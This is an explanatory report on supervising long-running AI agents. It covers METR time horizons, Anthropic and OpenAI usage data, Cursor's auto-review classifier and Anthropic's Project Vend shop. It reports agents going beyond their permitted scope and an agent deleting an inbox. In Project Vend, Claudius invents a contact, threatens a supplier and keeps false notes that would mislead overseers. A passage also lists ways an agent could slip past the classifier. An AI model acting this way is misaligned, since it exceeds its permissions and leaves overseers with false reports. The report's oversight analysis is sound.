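# Human oversight of long-running autonomous AI systems

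## How long-running AI agents work and how people supervise them

Human oversight of AI agents means directing, checking and, if necessary, stopping AI systems that act on their own. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act, for instance by running code, sending messages or placing orders. A run is the stretch of work between a person giving the agent a goal and the next human input. A chatbot's run lasts seconds, but OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own computers, can work for hours at a time. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes early users who spend those hours checking logs and stepping in before things go wrong.

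Chemical plants, power stations and aircraft were running under automatic control decades before AI agents existed, with a person on hand to handle whatever the controls could not. Much of what researchers know about supervising automated systems comes from these industries.

### The agent's loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model itself is stateless, meaning it retains nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as such a model embedded in a persistent cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Software around the model sends it the goal, a list of the tools it may use and a record of all the steps so far. The model returns the next action, such as a command that runs a test. The software executes the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model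 returns a final answer instead of an action, or until a person or a spending limit ends the run.

Many older programs also run for months without human intervention. Foster's example is the Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state. A developer wrote its responses in advance, so a colleague could review them before the program went live. An agent chooses its actions during the run, based on its goal and what it finds. People can set its permissions and tools beforehand to limit what it can do, but they can only review its behaviour during the run or afterwards.

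The longer an agent runs, the more actions it takes and the more chances it has to make a mistake. Its record of commands, error messages and file contents also grows, and within a few hours it will exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. A common remedy is context compaction. As the record nears the limit, the software has a model summarize the earlier steps, drops the originals from the model's input and continues from the summary. From then on, the agent works from what the summary contains. A summary written to help with the current task will tend to keep the goal, the changed files and the current problem. It is more likely to omit an instruction such as "Ask before you delete anything" if nothing has come up for deletion yet, because nothing in the recent steps reflects that instruction.

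Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that memory in many agents is "either nonexistent or fragile". The same article mentions an agent that lost an instruction to ask before acting and emptied its owner's inbox. Developers can restore fixed instructions after every compaction. Withholding the permission in software is more reliable, because the rule then doesn't depend on the agent's record.

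An agent's information can become outdated while it works. A calendar it read at nine may be wrong by noon. Some surprises are more serious. An edge case is a rare situation within the system's normal setting that its design or testing did not cover. For example, an agent that manages someone's calendar might have to book a call for 1:30 a.m. on the night the clocks go back, when 1:30 occurs twice. A shift is a change in the circumstances themselves, so that what worked before may no longer work. If the owner's office moves across town, the twenty minutes the agent has always left for travel may no longer be enough for any appointment. A person can settle the clock question with one answer, but the office move is harder to supervise because months of good bookings are now poor evidence that the next one will be good.

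### Forms of oversight

Under approval, a person must agree before the agent takes an action. Under monitoring, the agent acts freely while a person or a program watches and can step in. In an interruption, a human stops the agent while it is working. In an escalation, the agent or its software stops the work to ask a human for a decision.

One deployment can use all of these. For example, an agent might merge duplicate entries in a customer database on its own while a program counts its changes per minute. If the count suddenly jumps, the database manager halts the agent. The agent asks before merging two entries that share a name but not an address, and it cannot delete an entry until the manager clicks a button to approve it.

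Approval looks safer than monitoring or escalation, but it takes the most human time. At 30 seconds a decision, a person needs three hours and twenty minutes to review 400 actions, and the last hundred will probably get less care than the first. Monitoring takes less time per action, but interrupting the agent helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Escalation saves the most human effort, but it depends on the agent detecting when it needs help, and a model that is wrong without any sign of doubt will not escalate.

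Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a security system in which agents investigate each alert, query databases of known threats, filter out false alarms and then decide whether the case warrants a human's attention. This spares analysts thousands of warnings. A wrong decision either blocks legitimate customers or lets an intruder into the network. With this design, analysts may never see an alert that an agent wrongly dismissed.

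The right kind of supervision depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake. An irreversible action is one that people cannot undo without unacceptable loss or effort, such as deleting data without a backup. Approval comes before the action, and so does escalation if the agent asks, but an interruption may come after the data is gone. It therefore makes sense to require approval for the few irreversible actions and let the agent do the rest without it. The consultant Breeanna Whitehead recommended roughly this to Goldman: delegate some work fully, give some a quick review and keep some for people. In Whitehead's experience, most users either trust the agent too much and clean up afterwards, or check every output and end up with more work than before.

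### How errors accumulate

Anadkat also told Goldman that a system that gets 95% of its individual steps right becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow, a point that comes up often in discussions of agents. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the run fails if any step does, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the probability of success is about 36% for 20 steps and about 0.6% for 100 steps.

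Long runs can succeed more often than the formula predicts because it leaves out repair. When a program fails its test, for example, the agent can read the error message, change a line and run the test again, losing only a minute. Suppose the agent or a checking program catches and fixes 90% of errors. If each step has a 5% chance of going wrong and 10% of errors slip through, each step has a 0.5% chance of doing lasting damage. The chance of getting through 20 steps without lasting damage rises to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%.

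Agents seem to have improved in large part because they have become better at recovering from their mistakes. In the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can handle mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

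Repair allows longer runs, but it doesn't remove the limit on their length. With the same 90% repair rate, a 200-step run succeeds about 37% of the time, roughly the same as a 20-step run without repair. The 90% rate is also too high for some kinds of error. Unlike a crash, a wrong guess about what the customer wanted produces no obvious sign of failure. Even when someone notices an error within seconds, such as a deletion, they may have no backup to restore.

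The assumption of independence is also shaky. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's standard is six attempts per task, and six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way only about 3% of the time, so the model's success depended mostly on the task rather than on chance. Where the model always fails, another attempt by the same model does not help, and the run needs a different model, a better instruction or a person.

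### Time horizons

METR summarizes such results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures length by how long skilled humans take. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

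The 2025 paper put the horizon of o3, another OpenAI model, at around 110 minutes, and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling every 131 days among models released since 2023. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it then added much longer ones. The results appeared that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours at 50% success and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase it tenfold in a year.

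The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set and had estimated the others. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and advised against taking the number literally.

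Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get steadily harder. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

The 27-hour horizon, whatever its exact value, measures how hard a task is in hours of human work, not how long an agent can be left alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is five times as fast gets through 27 hours of human work in under five and a half hours. If it were left alone for a whole day on one connected project, it could be far past its horizon by the evening.

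Half the attempts at a task as long as a model's 50% time horizon fail, and few employers would leave a worker unsupervised at that failure rate. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14 and a half hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and Cotra's figure of 12 hours dates from after that.) Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of about fourteen. Extending the same curve to 90% gives a horizon of around 14 minutes. If the curve for a 27-hour model has a similar shape, its 80% horizon would be about two hours, though this is an extrapolation. Many supervisors would want to know something closer to the 99% horizon, but METR does not report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

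The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR makes them self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, and it says that agents do worse on messier work. METR tried some messier work in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's index of model capability.

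*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) pushes this furthest. It compares 80% horizons in data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use with a projection from benchmark scores. The projection for September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the OpenAI figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the Google one (about 9 minutes). These ratios probably exaggerate the gap, since METR's own November tests found a horizon of about the same length as the projection at only 50% success. Some tasks that employees give to an agent may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. But even if the benchmark horizon is only two hours, which is a guess, 12 minutes is a tenth of that, and office work is more like the work in Naam's data than the tasks in METR's test set.

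Time horizons are not very informative about agents that do many small jobs. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. An assistant that answers a thousand emails with 99% reliability will send about ten bad replies, even though each email is a much shorter task than its time horizon.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

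As agents improve, supervisors will have to step in less often. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the supervisor's job gets harder as automation improves. She was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers there tended to regard the human operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. Operators were left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody had planned as a job. They mostly watched the automatic system and took over when it failed.

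Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after enough months of watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing the results, and recall it well only if they use it often. The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators also need more skill than usual during a takeover, because something is already wrong.

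Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited wartime and postwar vigilance research, which had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right.

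*AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a software practitioner's blog, applies Bainbridge's argument to offices where AI agents do the work and a person monitors them. The argument transfers only in part, because Bainbridge's operators often had minutes or seconds to respond, while someone supervising a coding agent can usually pause it and spend an hour reading. Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure. She advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap, and worrying about the processes that someone must keep stable, such as an aircraft in the air. An agent writing a report can be stopped partway through, but one moving a company's live database is more like the aircraft.

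The limit on attention probably applies almost fully to supervising agents, since very little happens in a scrolling log of successful steps. Bainbridge's point about camouflage probably applies too. An automatic controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides the trend until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Similarly, when an agent repairs nine errors in ten, the supervisor sees a smooth run, and the errors that get through are the ones that were hard to see.

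The loss of skill is harder to judge from a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated systems of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same worry applies to agents, because many of the people who now review their code learned to program by hand, but it will take years to find out how much it matters. Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for part of every shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies rather than fixed responses. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

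## Coding agents in daily use: when people approve, interrupt or leave the agent alone

Software developers were the first large group to work with agents every day, and the companies that make coding agents record how their customers supervise the agents. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that reads a developer's files, edits the code and runs commands.

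The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end, and parts of the analysis cover 500,000 sessions. Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. These calls come from a much wider range of agents, but Anthropic cannot link them into sessions, so it cannot use them to measure how long an agent runs.

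Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying conversations, so Claude rated how complex each task was, how risky each action was and whether a person was involved. The company checked these ratings against internal data where it could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported it when there was none, so the study's figures for human involvement are upper limits.

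### How long people let the agent work

Anthropic timed each run from the moment Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median run lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes.

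Runs this long would occur in only about one session in 250. This estimate is based on about four runs per session, the typical number in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a June follow-up that covers about 400,000 sessions.

The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly even as new models came out. If the models' ability had been the main limit, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic therefore suspects that the rise came from regular users trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious tasks, and from improvements to the product. But if users took several weeks to switch to a new model, that would also smooth out a jump. The company suggests that the percentile later fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If the holiday explanation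 is right, hobby projects also inflated the January peak, and the lasting increase was smaller than the percentile's near-doubling.

Elapsed time is a rough measure of autonomy, because a run can get shorter while the agent does more on its own. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and so does an agent that splits its work among helper agents.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, far above 42 minutes, but warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The gap is smaller than it looks, because an agent working at five times human speed would do five hours of human work in one hour. That is not much longer than the longest runs in Claude Code, and the agent would fail at half of such tasks. Many of the runs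 behind the 45-second median are probably short because the user asked for something small.

Usage within Anthropic provides better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These employees know the tool unusually well, so other companies might not see the same results.

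### From approval to interruption

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval to let it act without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

These experienced users interrupted the agent more often, even though they seem to trust it more. Users with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of runs, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users check every action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it go ahead and step in when something goes wrong.

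The API data show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. They were therefore less involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Anthropic says involvement likely falls because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

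The interruption rate rises with experience, which is evidence against the simplest worry, that people switch on auto-approval and stop looking. If most of them did that, interruptions would become rarer with experience. It is much harder to tell how closely experienced users watch, because other things could have pushed the rate up.

In Anthropic's June study, Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. A novice's prompt set off about 5 actions on average, and an expert's about 12, or 2.4 times as many. Knowing the task is different from having used Claude Code many times. But if runs grow by the same proportion as users gain experience with the tool, interruptions per action would fall by a quarter, even though experienced users interrupt 1.8 times as many runs.

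Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely users supervise the agent. Anthropic acknowledges this in a note, along with the effect of the default settings. A new user who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it when Claude asks for permission, but would have to interrupt Claude if auto-approval were on. Part of the increase in interruptions could therefore come from users making the same amount of correction at a different point.

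The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start, while more cautious users may have stopped using the agent or used it less. The share of auto-approved sessions could then rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

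Both rates are also averages, and the people who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt. If nobody watched the 40% of sessions on auto-approval, and users interrupted 15% of runs in the other sessions, the average would be 9%, the same as in Anthropic's data. This extreme case is probably not what happened, but it is consistent with the averages.

Anthropic's reading seems right for at least some users, since an interruption usually means that someone was looking. But interruption rates don't measure how well users catch the mistakes that matter. A person who interrupts 9% of runs could be catching nearly all of the agent's serious errors or hardly any. Finding out would require data on what share of those errors users notice in time, and how that share changes with experience.

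The June study has some indirect evidence on this. It counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Users Claude rated as novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and those rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Success was less common in sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same step. Experts reached a verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, and novices in 4% of theirs. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

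Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. People in software-related jobs had a verified success in about 30% of sessions, and people in other jobs in about 26%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow and notices when it gets an unusual month-end case wrong. That accountant can supervise the agent well without reading the code. This somewhat eases Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, since an accountant who no longer writes scripts may still practise accounting. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may look more expert because the session went well. One sign of expertise, for example, was that the user corrected Claude rather than the other way round.

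In the same study, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. When Claude made most of the planning decisions as well, it took about 16 actions per prompt, compared with about 8 when the user kept control of execution. A supervisor who wants to catch a bad command therefore has to check the execution decisions, which users mostly leave to the agent.

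### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed runs and 500,000 interruptions by the reason for stopping. The table gives the most common reasons, whose percentages do not add up to 100%.

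| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
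| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The right-hand side of the table is relevant to how closely people watch the agent. About a third of interruptions supplied context or corrected something, and some of the 17% in the next row also caught a real problem, such as an agent doing far more than the user wanted. Many of the others happened because the user had what they needed or had changed their mind, not because of a mistake.

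When Claude stopped on its own, it was mostly to get the job right rather than to avoid harm. Most often, it asked the developer to choose between approaches, which is useful when the developer would otherwise get the wrong design. In 12% of stops, Claude lacked a password or some other access, so it may have been unable to continue. In only 11%, it asked for approval before an action, which is the kind of stop that would protect a database from deletion.

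Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, as one would expect from a model with some sense of when it is unsure. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts, may affect the number of questions. The larger problem for a supervisor is that this number leaves out every case in which Claude should have asked and didn't.

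Requiring approval for irreversible actions can cover part of this gap. In the API sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 400 actions would include about three, which a person could review in a minute or two.

The estimate is rough. Claude made it by looking at single tool calls, often without being able to tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Nor are irreversible actions spread evenly, since an agent that answers customers' emails takes one every time it replies. And 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. Anthropic also estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, which leaves a fifth with no visible safeguard. (Some of those may have had one that Anthropic could not see, such as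 a person who reviews the results later.)

Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering, and Claude Code is used almost entirely for it. Software work is unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run the code, test it and compare it with the previous version before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic expects that people in those fields may be slower to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent.

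### Approval fatigue and automatic review

When people see too many permission requests, they tend to stop reading them and approve actions without checking them. This is called approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe it as a safety problem in its own right. They work at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents.

Gomes and McPeak report no measurements of approval fatigue, but the number of requests could plausibly cause it. In Anthropic's June data, a session has about four runs of around ten actions each, so a user who approves every action would face about 40 requests per session and about 2,000 over the first 50 sessions. Nearly all of these actions would be harmless, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events. Fatigue could also explain the rise in auto-approval. Anthropic attributes the rise to gradually growing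 trust, but users who were tired of the requests would turn them off too.

Cursor's Auto-review uses a second, smaller AI model to decide whether the agent may go ahead. Most actions skip this classifier, either because they are on an allowlist of commands the agent may always run or because they run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do. The classifier reviews the rest just before they run. It judges each action by what the user asked for and how much harm a mistake would cause, and it is stricter when the potential harm is greater. It can also open files, because the safety of running a script depends on what the script contains.

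When the classifier blocks an action, the agent first gets an explanation and can try something safer, such as a narrower command. Only some blocks lead to a question for the user. This design is meant to reserve human attention for cases that the two models cannot resolve.

According to Gomes and McPeak, the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode. They say some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These are the vendor's own figures. Users of Auto-review probably do see far fewer requests, but comparing 4% with 40% does not establish a tenfold reduction, because the 4% covers only reviewed actions, while the 40% comes from a few organizations and apparently covers all their agents' actions.

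Cursor's figures also do not show how many harmful actions get through, because Cursor gives no miss rate. The miss rate cannot be inferred from a low block rate. If the classifier reviews 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and blocks 400, the block rate is 4% whether those 400 include all 20 harmful actions or none of them.

Cursor tested the classifier before release. Its developers started with about 12 hours of their own sessions, removed duplicates and labelled 6,122 actions. Dangerous actions were too rare in these sessions, so they added invented cases in which an agent might read secret keys, change live data or follow instructions from an untrusted source. They also ran the same cases several times. If the classifier was inconsistent, for example allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, they took this as a sign that its rules were unclear and tightened them.

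These tests are sensible, but they cover what one company's developers do and the dangers that those developers thought of. An edge case is by definition something they missed. Some other gaps follow from the design:

- An action on the allowlist skips the review, even in a situation where it does harm.
- Several steps can each look harmless and cause damage together. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder and, an hour later, upload the whole folder to a public site.
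- The classifier judges an action by what the user asked for. If the user's instruction was ambiguous, or context compaction has removed it from the record that the classifier sees, the action may look justified.
- The explanation after a block is meant to lead the agent to a safer method, but it could also lead to a different command with the same effect.

If the person at the end of the chain gets one question a day, they will probably read it more carefully than someone who gets 200. But the person who gets one will also know less about what the agent has been doing, and the questions they get will be the difficult ones. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same problem.

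Companies also have to decide whether agents can change production software, the live version that customers use, without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either allowed this for some changes, relying on automated checks alone, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who responded, but the surveys don't show businesses steadily giving agents more control.

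### OpenAI's records of its research agents

The median run in Claude Code is a small job, but agents also get much larger ones. In May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. OpenAI has also published figures, based on records from its own research staff, on how often agents need help with large tasks.

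OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents became more successful between January and July but still needed a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

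A researcher who intervened may have saved a run that was about to fail, or may have had a new idea halfway through, and the count of interventions doesn't distinguish the two. Even so, some of the successes would probably have been failures if the agents had worked alone. A success rate that includes human help is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would succeed without it.

On November 18, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title, estimating how often agents succeed without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those in the September report.

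That is fast progress for seven months, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This could have a large effect because success rates vary widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. If a team at first delegated only inference and serving code, then switched 39% of its tasks to monitoring, its success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with the same model.

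The figures could also understate the improvement if the tasks within each time band got harder. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Some of the improvement is almost certainly real, since METR has found rapid growth on fixed sets of tasks, where people's choices about what to delegate can't affect the result.

The level in October is more useful to a supervisor than the trend. An agent that succeeds unaided at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks fails or needs a person in the other 54%. Public models reach about the same success rate on METR's tidier tasks at 27 hours. A company that used benchmark results to decide how long to leave its agents alone would probably leave them too long. The spread between 79% and 25% also suggests that a single rule for all tasks is a poor idea, because the same agent may need an occasional check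 on one job and close supervision on another.

Tests would not catch some of the agents' weaknesses. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". A badly chosen experiment can run without errors and still waste a week. The same article describes a division of work at Anthropic that partly accounts for this. Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair on its own, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, the one step that would change a system in use.

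In July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its model training after agents went beyond their permitted scope. Its use of agents kept growing. In mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. By the November report, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, and according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. A researcher who spent the whole day watching agents could then spend about ten and a half minutes on each hour of agent work. Researchers have other things to do, so most of what the agents do must go unwatched, and someone has to decide which parts to check.

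## A shop run by Claude: small errors and changed circumstances over weeks

A coding agent usually hands its work back within minutes, and the developer can test it before anyone depends on it. A shop keeps running, so a bad price set on Monday still loses money on Friday, and customers remember which arguments got them a discount. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes how the agent lost money, mostly through small mistakes.

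The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, was Claude Sonnet 3.7, instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions have a placeholder for the starting balance. Claudius could search the web, set prices, write emails and message its customers, who were Anthropic staff, on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model's input.

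Claudius decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius received human input constantly, but mostly from customers who wanted something rather than from anyone responsible for the shop's results.

### How the first shop lost money

The shop's largest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. The shop's net worth fell faster after that purchase than at any other time.

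Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand just once, by 45 cents. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff refrigerator next to the shop had it for free.

Customers soon found that Claudius would lower a price if they pressed it. It handed out discount codes on Slack, let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed the point was excellent and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish the codes. It was offering them again within days, so a supervisor who had read only that conversation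 would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had invented. An invented account name causes no error message, so only someone who knew the correct account could spot the mistake.

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

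Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting with security, also invented, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. It gave staff this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. Anyone who had checked on it through its notes would have found a tidy but false account of what had happened.

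### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that the business did much better than before. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare, although the report gives no total profit.

Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. It could set itself reminders and collect payment before it placed an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

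Anthropic counts required procedures among the most helpful changes. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the answers were realistic.

A separate agent for custom merchandise, Clothius, also did well. Many of its T-shirts, hats and other products made a decent profit, and it even made money on some tungsten cubes after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs. But the company introduced all these changes over several months, along with the new models, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

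### An AI manager built on the same model

Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel they shared.

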